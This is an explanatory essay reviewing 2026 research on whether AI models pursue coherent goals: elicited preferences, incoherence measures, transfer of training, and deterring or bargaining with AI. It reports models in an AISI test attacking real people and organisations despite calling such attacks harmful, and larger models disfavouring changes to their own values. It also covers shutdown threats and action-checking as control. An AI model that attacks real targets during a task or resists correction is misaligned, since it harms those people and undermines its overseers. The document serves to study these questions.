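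With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite choices. A shopping agent could buy a different hotel room because its programmer phrased the question differently.

Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so a human adviser might be no more consistent. The models were also judging what someone else would pay. Their answers show that a programmer can't safely assume everything a model reports about a customer reflects one utility function, but they don't show whether the model has an objective of its own.

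### Reasoning, fear and expected value

Reasoning has a clearer effect on choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied them more often with reasoning switched on. Without other instructions, reasoning models also tended to maximise expected winnings. Such a model would choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average.

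This behaviour was easy to change. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. This was irrational if the goal was to maximise expected winnings, but it suited the goal of playing the frightened character in the prompt well enough. An experimenter who tested the model only with neutral prompts would have concluded that it maximises expected value, which was false under the fear prompt.

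Models' beliefs can be fairly coherent even when their preferences are not. If B either happens or doesn't, the probability of A should satisfy:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

*Latent Coherence* (2026) asked seven models for these probabilities separately and found that two frontier models' answers were within about 2 percentage points of the formula on average. Such a model might forecast well, but what it would do with the forecast depends on its objective.

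### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's elicited preferences work as goals, it should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

They first had each model choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and government policies. They fitted utilities by the same method as Mazeika and colleagues and tested them on choices left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 94.4% of these choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. By this standard, the models had clear and consistent preferences.

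The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. In each prompt, the researchers described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, compared the two pieces of writing in both orders, and the majority decided the winner.

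There were 8,400 such pairs. The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is what we would expect if the promised outcome made no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

The researchers also checked whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work.

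| Change to the prompt | Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promise a preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal directly for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" at the task | Call it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise to fund something harmful | No promise | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could detect the improvement. Some of it was visible in the text. For example, reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words and proposed more concrete remedies.

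Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations for the lack of an effect. Wider gaps in utility did not produce more wins, as they should have if the gaps had been too small to matter. The appeal for effort did help, which it should not have if the models had already been doing their best for the dispreferred outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

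A model might still care about these outcomes but doubt that a sponsor would pay for them. The models did not ignore the sponsor, since they wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this could be a learned reaction to alarming words rather than a judgement about consequences. A real and verifiable promise would be a better test. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost.

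Perhaps the models mainly aim to produce whatever kind of response the prompt calls for. This would fit most of these results, as well as the frightened model that stopped gambling. Appealing for effort or calling the model world-class is a way of asking for better work, while making a promise about giant pandas is not. This is only a hypothesis, and it is vague and needs careful testing, but it would explain how a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked for a ranking and disregard that ranking when asked for an essay.

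Preferences may carry over better to tasks that resemble the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity resembles the original questions because it is also a choice between outcomes, unlike writing a good essay.

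### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A gap between answers and conduct matters more when the conduct is dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

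The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. But telling it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often.

The model may have carried out the attacks because it falsely believed that the person was not real, or because it gave more weight to finishing its task than to avoiding harm. Either way, anyone who had interviewed the model about its values and expected it to act on them would have been badly wrong.

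### A wrong goal or no goal?

When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing a different objective, or its behaviour may serve no objective at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached this question by splitting a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. For numerical answers, the average squared error is:

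error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first model makes the same mistake every time. The second is right on average but wrong on every attempt. The third gets the answer right half the time and gives an answer that is too high the other half.

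The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system should behave. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question and adapted the formula to multiple-choice answers and to programs that pass some tests and fail others.

Their clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget did not have the same effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence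 in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts also helped, because it reduces variance without affecting bias. If the third model in the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

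Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents and less often come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems trained on a badly chosen objective. Greater ability would make these systems' errors vary less, but the systems would still pursue the wrong goal.

### What critics of the study say

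The LessWrong writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the results on model size are weaker than the paper suggests. He says larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied below the post that error-incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But those two were a survey in which people ranked animals, machines and organisations by intelligence and coherence, and the experiment with small models imitating a program, while the results for ordinary language models were mixed.

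RobertM also objects that a model's error can be mostly variance even when there is hardly any error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and far less bias would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure but could still be extremely capable. The researcher replied that such a model would be safer than one with mostly systematic errors, since its mistakes would be unlikely to serve the same unwanted goal each time. Another of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised their blog post to explain that the measure covers only how errors divide between bias and variance. It therefore differs from the coherence of preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe.

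The finding about reasoning length has been challenged too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. This would weaken the claim that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, but the pattern would be just as useful for predicting when a model will be inconsistent.

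The biggest limitation of using bias and variance to judge whether a model has a goal is that both depend on the target. Suppose a firm wants parcels delivered in 20 minutes, and a driver always takes the route that uses the least fuel. The trip takes 20 minutes on quiet days and 40 on busy ones, which are equally common. Measured against the firm's target, the driver has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so half of the error looks like inconsistency, even though the driver makes the same choice for the same reason every day.

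The researcher who replied to RobertM says that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true if researchers measure that outcome. If they measure something unrelated to the model's goal, the results may vary as much as the driver's delivery times.

Bias doesn't prove that a model has a different goal, either. A model that always answers 12 may have the goal of misleading, or it may have learned a wrong formula. RobertM makes this point about the small models trained to imitate a program, whose systematic errors came from lack of ability. As with the courier, measuring results alone isn't enough to separate ability from aim.

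### Three kinds of consistency in newer models

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question from several more recent models and found that wrong answers were often the same option, especially in larger models and those designed for reasoning. This is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. For example, the third model in the table above always answers 14 when it is wrong, but its error-incoherence is still 50% because its other answers are right.

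A model can also fail one version of a task and succeed at a similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its prompts into families of four similar tasks. If a model lacked a particular ability, it should tend to fail several prompts in the same family. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reliably solved all four prompts in 80.5% of families, only slightly more than the 77.4% expected if its failures were unrelated. Other leading models' failures within a family were similarly weakly related. However, different models often failed the same prompt, so the failures were not purely random. Particular wordings seem to cause trouble for many models.

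Within a single task, failures tend to occur together. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on computer tasks that involve conflicts between several agents, and checked each result in several ways. Models tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four. They failed just one, two or three checks less often than they would have if the errors were independent. An early mistake or a consistent but wrong plan could make everything after it go wrong.

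To tell whether a model's failure reflects a goal it pursues across tasks, an investigator has to look at repeated attempts, similar tasks and the rest of the same attempt. If a model always fails in the same way on one prompt but succeeds on a rephrased version, the failure is little evidence of a goal that it would pursue elsewhere.

### Does training in one area carry over to others?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour spreading from the situations they train it on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero in a separate test where the model itself faced a dilemma in a fictional setting. Training models on stories about AI systems that behave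 well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped.

By contrast, training a model on cases like those in the test raised its test score but did not improve its results in separate audits. A developer who saw only the test score would have thought the training had worked. Training on advice about dilemmas may carry over better because it teaches reasons that apply in many settings, whereas training on one kind of case may teach a model to recognise that kind of case.

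Mazeika and colleagues also found some transfer when they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model became less politically biased on questions that had not appeared in training. Those questions were also about preferences, though, so the result doesn't show that the training would affect how the model writes essays or repairs software.

Such successes do not seem typical. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising his company's experience, not reporting an experiment, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own methods.

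*Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that intelligent systems, including humans, have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts, and doubts that one fixed utility function governs everything they do. This account, presented as low-confidence speculation, would fit this pattern. One could always write a single utility function that refers to the context, as with Grace's agent who values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, but an observer would have to study each context separately to learn what the function is.

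### Can people deter an AI system or bargain with it?

Some arguments about AI safety treat an AI system as a rational agent with a stable objective. On that assumption, people could deter misbehavior by threatening to shut the system down, or gain its cooperation by offering something that serves its objective. Both methods work only if the threatened or promised outcome matters to the system when it acts.

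Suppose a system gains 10 from a forbidden action but loses 50 if people catch it and shut it down, which happens with probability q. The action's expected value is 10 − 50q, so the system should hold back if q is above 20%. A developer might get the figure of 50 by asking the system to choose between outcomes. But if the system's answers about shutdown don't affect what it does while repairing software, the real penalty in that setting is zero, and no chance of being caught will deter it.

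Zhou and Ackerman in effect tried a small bargain with each model, offering it an outcome it had ranked highly in exchange for good work, but the offer did not improve the work. This is evidence that bargains based on elicited preferences don't work, at least for models and promises like these. It is weaker evidence about a system that has a strong goal of its own, because a negotiator who discovered that goal could offer something that serves it.

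The same caution applies to threats. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave less favourable rankings to futures in which their own values changed, especially when the change reversed a strong preference. The researchers note that these rankings do not show that today's models resist such changes. It is equally unclear whether threatening to retrain a model would make it behave better.

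Inconsistent behaviour creates a different problem, because a threat can only prevent actions that depend on the consequences the system expects. Suppose a model keeps an agreement in 99% of runs and breaks it at random in the other 1%. Over 500 runs, the chance of at least one breach is more than 99%. A harsher penalty won't help if the breaches come from confusion. Limiting what the model can do, or having another system check its actions before they take effect, could help whether the cause is confusion or a different goal, because neither measure depends on knowing the system's objective.

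Incentives work on AI systems during reinforcement learning because training changes the model itself. This doesn't require the model to want a high score or care about promises. Offering a reward in a prompt doesn't change the model in this way, so the effect of rewards in training is not evidence that the finished model will respond to offers.

Before relying on a threat or a bargain, developers could test it in the setting where they need it to work. They could compare how a model behaves when it is offered an outcome it ranks highly, one it ranks low, and none, using outcomes it can verify. If the offer changes the model's behavior on one kind of task, that would justify using it there, but developers would have to repeat the test before using it for another kind.
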